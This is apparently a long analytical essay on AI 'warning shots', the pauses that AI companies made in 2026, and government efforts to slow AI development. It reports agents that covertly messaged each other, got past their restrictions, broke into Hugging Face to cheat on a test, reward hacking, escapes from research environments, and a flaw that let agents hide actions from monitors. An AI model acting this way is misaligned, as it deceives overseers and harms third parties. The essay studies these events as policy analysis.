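On 4 August 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could enforce a halt, published a framework for judging possible warning shots, in a post called *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*. It has eight criteria:

- Likely: the event could plausibly happen, given what people know now.
- Timely: it happens while people can still prevent a catastrophe.
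- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: the harm comes quickly enough for people to experience it as a single moment. Otherwise they may get used to it by degrees.
- Unexpected: it surprises the people whose minds it needs to change.
- Attribution: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not this is true.
- Backlash: it turns people against further AI development, and doesn't make them keener on it.
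- Response availability: a well-prepared policy already exists, with supporters in a position to promote it.

The team grades each type of event on the first seven. It leaves out the eighth because whether a policy is available depends on what people prepare beforehand, not on the event.

A pandemic created with AI's help would do well on three of the criteria, since it would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. But it might not be timely, because it might overwhelm governments without slowing AI research much. It would also be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and here they would also have to show that AI had made a real difference. An AI company's records might show this, but the company might have deleted them or might not disclose them. Even if everyone blamed AI, they might want more of it to design vaccines and detect the next outbreak.

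Military uses of AI are less likely to cause a backlash. About 80,000 US personnel already use Maven, a system that helps commanders find targets, and armed forces have adopted such tools gradually and mostly in secret. Generals who see them work want more of them. Robots that fight or police people would be much more viscerally disturbing, but Ukraine has used machines in assaults without causing a global outcry, and its commanders credit them with saving soldiers' lives. If police robots did cause outrage at home, people might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the companies developing advanced AI. A sudden leap in drone software might alarm security officials, but they would probably respond by investing in it.

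Attacks on power, water or fuel supplies are likely, and AI's part in them may be fairly easy to detect. They also affect ordinary life. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States, and drivers queued for petrol after the company shut the pipeline down. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but the outage lasted only hours and most people outside the security profession soon forgot it. The public may also get used to cyberattacks, or governments may decide that they need better AI to defend against them. The team concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response.

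The team already favoured an immediate halt, and this affects what it counts as success. A moderate might see a cyberattack as very useful if it led to mandatory inspections and better security, but the team would count it as a failure if the companies went on building more capable systems. The team's demand for backlash makes sense if nothing short of a halt is enough, but someone who thinks alignment needs eighteen months of careful work could accept a much weaker reaction.

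A list of conditions can also make success look less likely than it is. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of meeting each of the seven graded conditions independently. Its chance of meeting all seven is only 21%. But there could be several warnings, and the chance that at least one of five such events meets every condition is 69%. In practice the events would be less independent, because people who had explained away one attack would find the next easier to explain away.

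The historical cases suggest that not all the conditions are necessary. Governments acted on CFCs even though the loss of an invisible gas over many years was neither sudden nor very visceral. The treaty on biological weapons and the Y2K repairs happened without a disaster. Attribution looks more important, since chemists could show what CFCs did and investigators could explain Three Mile Island, but nobody could prove that a laboratory had caused the pandemic. This weakens Soares's comparison, because governments might respond better to an AI accident with an obvious cause. His answer in *Will there be warning shots?* would be that even a small chance that research had killed millions should have been enough to prompt action.

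The view that a warning leads to action only if a policy is already available also has good support. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to. They think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were prepared. Before the 2026 rules on gain-of-function research, Senator Rand Paul had repeatedly proposed an independent agency to review risky projects, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The rules include a similar review body.

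*Preparing for a warning shot* offers a more hopeful reason to prepare, which is that an incident can open discussion of measures that had seemed politically impossible. Governments find it hard to justify costly rules against a danger nobody has seen. After an incident, supporters of a pause or compulsory oversight can present their proposals as a response to a failure that has already happened.

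### Whether people need a disaster at all

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks governments could act without a warning shot. In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026), he reports that concern about AI has grown throughout the more than 15 years he has followed the subject, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He thinks most people haven't paid attention to the danger or understood it, rather than being indifferent to it, and that smaller incidents and public statements can change this. Job losses might also turn voters against AI before any system escapes control.

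Krueger's main argument is that people compare AI with the wrong dangers. With those dangers, politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting, because it was unlikely to kill them. An AI takeover could kill everyone, including politicians, so he argues that they would treat it as seriously as a possible war once they understood this. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

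But how governments responded to the danger of nuclear weapons is a reason for pessimism. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, and the American effort that followed led to the Manhattan Project. Krueger notes that after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, before the two countries had settled those details. Fear for their own lives made leaders act quickly, but mostly to build the weapon before an enemy did. Fear would have the effect Krueger wants only if leaders feared the technology itself more than their rivals.

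One reader of his post doubted that leaders would reason their way to this conclusion, because most people change their beliefs when they feel something strongly. But the reader thought the frightening event could be fictional, and suggested realistic stories, films and a video game about AI going wrong.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems would fail visibly before a takeover. In 2020 Kokotajlo asked other researchers how likely a warning shot was, counting only an event that changed the minds of more than half the relevant people who had dismissed the risk. He thought that only a narrow range of AI systems would be clever enough to do frightening damage but still liable to fail if they tried to take over. A system in that range would probably realise that it could fail, and wait. He could imagine one gambling on a 1% chance of success because it had little to gain by waiting,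 but he put the probability of something like that at about 5%.

Paul Christiano replied that by this standard COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning about pandemics either. He expected plenty of smaller failures that would look like malice, such as AI employees that embezzle money, assistants that threaten their users and military systems that desert. A system can scare people even if it is nowhere near able to conquer a country. Kokotajlo's view is most plausible if every dangerous system wants to take over and hides this until it can win, a scenario Christiano thought only 10–20% likely.

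Several systems have since behaved roughly as Christiano expected, though often in laboratory tests. *Will there be warning shots?* says that around 2010 some people thought the world would take notice if an AI system ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. By 2025 AI systems had done both in tests, and most people were not alarmed. Soares and Yudkowsky partly blame the mildness of these incidents. A system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so each incident looks only slightly worse than the last and soon stops being news.

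A near miss can even reassure people. One comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives the example of the Cold War, when commanders several times came close to launching nuclear weapons. Some people conclude that the danger was real, and others that it was exaggerated because no war followed. The essayist Gwern argues that the idea of a warning shot is circular in practice, because people who say they are waiting for one mean that they will believe in the risk when something convinces them of it. The label "warning shot" is therefore poor evidence of what people will do about an event. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that OpenAI, in its public account of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, described the attack as a "warning shot". About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in it.

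Christiano added that as developers fixed such failures one by one, the only dangerous systems left might be those that could hide their goals and wait. The earlier failures would then be useful warnings only if people realised that a well-behaved system could have the same goals as the ones that failed.

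## Whether AI companies slow down when they have reason to

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that AI systems they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers, and both companies stopped some of their work. Their response is better evidence of how AI companies will behave than the history of hospitals or nuclear power stations, because it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic had publicly stated almost three years earlier under what conditions it would pause.

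### Anthropic's promise

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules about catastrophic risk. The rules set out the safeguards required at each level of AI ability. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

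Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to follow the industry recommendations alone. It still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could squeeze two years of AI progress into one, in two situations:

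- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, the case pessimists worry about most. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Both promises depend on firm evidence about competitors, so uncertainty will usually leave the company free to carry on.

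In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed the change partly on ambiguous tests. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. This left the company with little evidence to persuade governments and competitors. It also complained of a political climate that put growth and competitiveness ahead of safety. Some safeguards were also beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

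Anthropic also argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises. Many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

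Anthropic changed its rules and gave up the promise before reaching the levels at which the safeguards might have been impossible and a pause might have lasted a long time. In May 2025 it had introduced the safeguards for one important level, at what it called a reasonable cost. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that Anthropic would keep the promise only while doing so was easy can fairly claim to have been right. Anthropic was unusually open about its reasons, but the situation it described is just the sort of trap that Yudkowsky thought nobody could escape by acting alone.

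### The break-ins

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it never meant to release. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. In many of the training exercises, OpenAI hadn't given the agents internet access or any way to contact one another, but they found ways to get both. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a message for others on 12 May, and a team at the company noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access later that month.

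On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, but those in charge of the repair didn't know what the agents had been using the server for. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests. Within days the agents were exchanging messages again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They then gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had reported the break-in publicly on 16 July.

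Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some refused to take part. The agents were looking for a way to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but their written reasoning showed that they misunderstood how OpenAI would score the test, so the attack did not improve their results.

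OpenAI already had software that checks agents' written reasoning for dangerous behaviour, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. As at Three Mile Island, somebody in the company had seen the problem, but the warning didn't reach the people who could have prevented the accident. This was mainly a failure of competence, because nobody seems to have understood the danger and chosen to carry on.

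OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems, and these runs affected three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the test environment. In one case, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. Three models were involved, and only the newest stopped once it had identified its target as real.

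The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that it had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The complaint seems fair, since Anthropic looked only because of OpenAI's admission. But OpenAI's openness also led Anthropic to discover a serious problem within days.

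Anthropic became more critical of its models as it learned more. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe.

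### What the companies stopped

The companies' own accounts describe six main stops in 2026. One of them came before either company knew of any break-in.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What it did before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the exercises it uses for reinforcement learning | About a month from April | Rebuilt its review process and fixed the faulty exercises, which made up over 10% of the total |
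| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests | Internal tests briefly from 23 July; outside tests of unreleased models until some time in August | Added monitoring, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; a few exercises were still on hold at the end of August | Added monitoring that can block an escape attempt |
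| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Tightened security and extended its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Set stricter safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October | Had its own agents attack its defences, then repaired the weaknesses they found |

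OpenAI did pause some training in August, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that it continued smaller training runs and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that straight after the July incident, the company also stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which tasks could resume. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give a figure. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

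OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down. Its Preparedness Framework, a counterpart to Anthropic's policy, requires special safeguards for a model with "critical" cyber abilities, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out such abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as the framework required, and voluntarily told the White House. On 1 September, 25 days after its announcement, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had critical cyber abilities, but judged its new safeguards good enough for release.

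The September pause followed a much smaller incident, in which a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained the incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before restarting on 1 October, the company set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents escaped from some, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws that let them out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline environments in which the company had resumed training.

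In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This decision differs from the pauses because the problem was in the model itself, so isolating the training environment more securely wouldn't fix it.

### Calls to slow down together

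Each of these companies stopped alone, but many of their staff wanted greater coordination on the speed of AI development. Employees of AI companies asked for this in a July letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic says the signatories included many of its employees and some of its senior leaders. The company says it can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but that preventing a race across the industry also takes other companies and governments. It said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate "as soon as possible".

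Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to letting in evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that development needs to be paced and promised to match that commitment.

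Evaluators inside AI companies could make other promises easier to keep, though they wouldn't slow anything down by themselves. Anthropic's remaining pledges to delay depend on good evidence about its competitors, most of which it now has to infer from what they choose to publish. If evaluators in each large company could confirm that the company's safeguards were as strong as it claimed, Anthropic would find it much harder to say that it lacked the evidence. A company that would gladly hold off if its rivals did too could also be more confident that they were doing so.

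Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can delay without an agreement, but leaving the decision to each company works only if they all judge well. As with Bensinger's fifty companies, that becomes less likely as the number of companies grows.

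### How good a warning it was

The July incident is a natural case for the eight conditions that the MIRI Technical Governance Team published two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. A reasonable scoring would be:

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | It happened, so similar events are plainly possible |
| Timely | Yes | It came while people could still prevent a takeover |
| Visceral | Barely | The agents took passwords and some private data, and nobody was hurt |
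| Sudden | Mostly | Hugging Face reported the attack within a week, though the signs had been building up since May |
| Unexpected | Partly | It surprised OpenAI's leaders, but AI systems had already tried to escape in laboratory tests |
| Attribution | Yes | OpenAI confirmed its agents' part and published extracts from their written reasoning |
| Backlash | Partly | Companies paused and talk of a slowdown grew, but AI development went on |
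| Response availability | Partly | Companies had monitoring they could extend, but no agreed way to slow down together |

The clear attribution matters most, because it was missing after the pandemic. OpenAI admitted responsibility within days and traced what its agents had done step by step, much as NASA's engineers traced the Apollo 1 fire. Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that AI companies could trace failures this way. OpenAI also found patterns in training that probably contributed, though it is much less clear that anyone can trace such behaviour to a particular fault inside a model.

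A break-in with no injuries was unlikely to cause mass protests, but the engineers and executives who had to act first could read the logs and didn't need a visible disaster to persuade them. This supports the readers of Soares's essay who expected warnings to work mainly by persuading developers. MIRI's team would still consider the result a failure, because the companies used their pauses to make further development safer.

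### Competence

Anthropic and OpenAI noticed the danger but handled it less well. After the July repair, OpenAI's agents had restored their message board and internet access by 8 July. After the much larger effort in August, a research model still got out in September, and so did the agents that later tested the defences. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but that is an undemanding standard for systems that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software.

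The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that outside reviewers found problems too. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the dangers of AI systems, found several weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

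Anthropic made a simpler mistake that had nothing to do with agents. In May 2025, it deployed new models with software to block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the software did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors, a gap that lasted until April 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic had cited the May 2025 safeguards as a success while explaining why it was dropping the promise to pause. No competitor forced it to leave the filters off, and switching them on would have been a small burden compared with delaying a model.

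The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks outside experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. In both 2025 editions, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for existential safety. The experts rely heavily on published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so the grades partly measure how well a company describes its precautions. They would have had little chance of finding out this way that Anthropic's filters were off or that OpenAI's monitors weren't running on certain tests.

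Some evidence suggests that the companies learned something. OpenAI adapted its hardest test tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding computers instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had a smaller part in the July incident, tried to do so in 56% of the tests with its usual safeguards removed. Astra never did. Christiano would expect this kind of improvement from developers who fix problems as they appear, but he also warned that such fixes might leave only the systems that hide their intentions. A model that recognised the test would have produced the same perfect score. The later trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra is another reason to be cautious about Astra's result.

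### Willingness

A moderate can point out that OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until more than five weeks after it traced the attack to its own agents. It also moved staff to safety work and accepted permanently higher costs. In September it stopped again, this time after an incident that didn't involve an attack on another company. If OpenAI were bound to keep failing, as Yudkowsky's law of continued failure suggests, it would have been more likely to treat the second incident as routine.

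Anthropic had acted even earlier, in February, when it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. It imposed the April freeze because its staff were producing training exercises faster than they could check them. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Anthropic made these costly decisions because of warning signs, before it knew that its models had harmed anyone.

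A pessimist will reply that the largest stops came after the harm, although some of OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehave in May. The stops were also short, and much work continued during them. Above all, each company decided for itself what had gone wrong, when it was safe to restart and how much to tell the public. OpenAI reported its October restart three weeks afterwards. The companies also control the rules by which others might judge them. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records four more revisions between April and July, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August.

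Both sides have the facts right, but the summer's events were a fairly easy test of whether companies are willing to slow down. The agents had taken control of some of OpenAI's own computers, so even a company that cared only about profit would have had to stop and repair them. Training that rewards cheating also makes products worse, so the pauses, like the Y2K repairs, served the companies' own interests. Slowing down to prevent a takeover is harder, because most of the benefit goes to other people. The nearest thing to evidence about whether a company would do that is Anthropic's decision in February to stop promising that it would.

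The pattern also fits Martin's account of a strong but short-lived reaction to the pandemic. In 2020 that was often enough, because a lockdown could start working within weeks. OpenAI's two pauses with a stated length add up to 25 days, less than 5% of the eighteen months that making AI safe might take on a fairly hopeful estimate. These pauses don't show the most time the company would give up, since it restarted when it thought it had finished the repairs. But nobody has yet seen what an AI company does when the repairs take a year. OpenAI could patch its servers in eleven days, but it may need much longer to make a model like GPT-6.1 Astra stay within its limits, and every month of delay gives a competitor more time to overtake it.

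## Whether governments would restrain AI and coordinate

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were short and voluntary. A pause of a year or more would probably need governments, since only they can make every competitor stop at once. Governments already have some power to block a finished model, but very little to slow the training of a new one.

### Powers that already exist

The European Union has the strongest written powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order a model off the European market. But these rules mainly cover models that companies offer to customers in Europe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran largely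 on unreleased research models, so the Commission would have had little power over them.

The EU also postponed a separate set of duties, which cover "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants. According to The National Law Review, a law that took effect in July 2026 moved some of these duties to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. The delay has little effect on the risk of AI takeover, but it suggests that European governments will postpone a rule when companies find it expensive.

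The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains, though legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois regulates how employers use AI in recruitment, which has little bearing on the risk of AI takeover. None of these laws requires a company to get permission before training a model.

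The Trump administration has opposed even modest state laws. In February 2026 it told the majority leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like California's. The bill had cleared a state house committee unanimously, but it then died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor later beat a sitting senator from his own party by more than two to one, so the bill doesn't seem to have hurt him with voters.

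Yet on 12 June, the same administration's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend customers' access to two of its AI models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the government gave little or no justification. Officials needed no new law to act, which is evidence against the view that Washington couldn't move quickly even if it wanted to. But the controls restricted who could use finished models, and Anthropic could still train new ones.

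In September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley has opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. Investigators can demand records, so they might find problems like Anthropic's unused filters sooner than outside experts would, but neither inquiry limits what the companies may train.

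### Promises that are hard to refuse

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which AI companies can give national security agencies up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. The reviews are voluntary, and the order gives the government no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

In practice the government soon had more influence than the order gave it. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who said officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. By October the government still hadn't published the framework for its reviews, which Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system. According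 to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't cooperate.

A company can be formally free to refuse but still have good reason to comply. A government that works this way can move fast, which is useful in an emergency. But a president can abandon an unpublished policy overnight, or use it to punish a company he dislikes. A foreign government also can't check whether the United States is following unpublished rules.

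The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary too. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on internal and external auditors, and that Trump favours "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and companies agreed on 3 December that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those controls should detect models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

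This is quick by government standards, and auditors may well catch some mistakes. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. The accord also doesn't require a company to slow down if an auditor finds something alarming.

Trump has also asked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on AI's risks and opportunities. DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in early October, in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, that the task force had 120 days to report, which gives it until early February.

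### What Congress might do

In November 2026 the Democrats won control of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

By early December there were three serious bills on advanced AI: SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before each release. Only SAFE deals directly with the speed of AI development. It would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and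 colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. SAFE would give the government the legal means for a controlled slowdown, though only within the United States.

SAFE has a Republican co-sponsor, but most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the limits on speed couldn't begin before the middle of 2028. Trump could also veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need votes from about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

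Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. A judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The News International reports that only the Commerce Department could request a suspension, and that no other agency could suspend a model. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, would almost certainly not have met the harm threshold. The tight limit addresses the Cato Institute's worry that officials could use vague powers against companies whose models they consider biased. But an AI system that hides its goals would not appear to pose an imminent threat until it acted, and by then a court order might be useless.

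### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024, and they went badly. The Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US limits on chip exports. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a technology as a trap. Still, later that year the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) says that the Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the powerful hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

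The United States and China began a new dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They agreed to talk again by November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments described the deal in almost the same words, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

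According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Taiwanese *United Daily News* reported that the next round of talks was set for 27 November.

Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen that month and agreed, according to Bessent, that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that they didn't put this in writing. Bessent added that the understanding wouldn't change the competition between the two countries. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called American companies' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and said the government was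 tightening its limits on chips.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for even a warning channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because in his view China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

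The two governments had hardly any formal contact about AI in May 2026, so an optimist can fairly say that they moved a long way in six months. They have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has offered to give up anything it wants, which an agreement to slow down would require.

### A slowdown until 2040

Two groups have worked out what such an agreement might contain. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The steps below come mostly from *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan.

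1. In the late 2020s a series of alarming models convinces the US president that the race is out of control. He proposes joint regulation, and China accepts. It shares many of the same fears, and it is behind, so an enforced tie is in its interest.
2. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and manufacture. They trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres. The planners estimate that each side could find 98.5% of the other's chips.
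3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.
4. From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba train stronger models in these data centres. Both governments set the same ceiling on ability and raise it together.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI systems about as able as the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment, inside data centres that they can't leave.
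6. Around 2040, once people are confident that AI systems are aligned, they give them final control over things like nuclear weapons. Human leaders go on making ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows.

The scenario is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction, because it assumes that American leaders will be wise. The United States makes only good decisions in it, while other countries behave realistically and cheat when it benefits them. The scenario is therefore better used as evidence that a plan could work if governments cooperated, not that they will cooperate, and it is presented only as plausible enough to aim for.

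The second step already looks hard. Lau and colleagues describe how US agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling chips. The Commerce Department finally put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026. If tracing one customer's chips is that difficult, tracing 98.5% of the world's supply is an ambitious target. Under Plan A, however, China would help search for smuggled chips.

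The fifth step depends on confining very capable AI systems. OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped from its research environments in 2026. The planners would limit the data leaving the building so tightly that copying a model out over the network would take decades. Companies under a joint ceiling would also have less reason to cut corners. The planners say these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so they would stop well short of building one.

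### A halt

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposed something stricter in a draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its main terms are:

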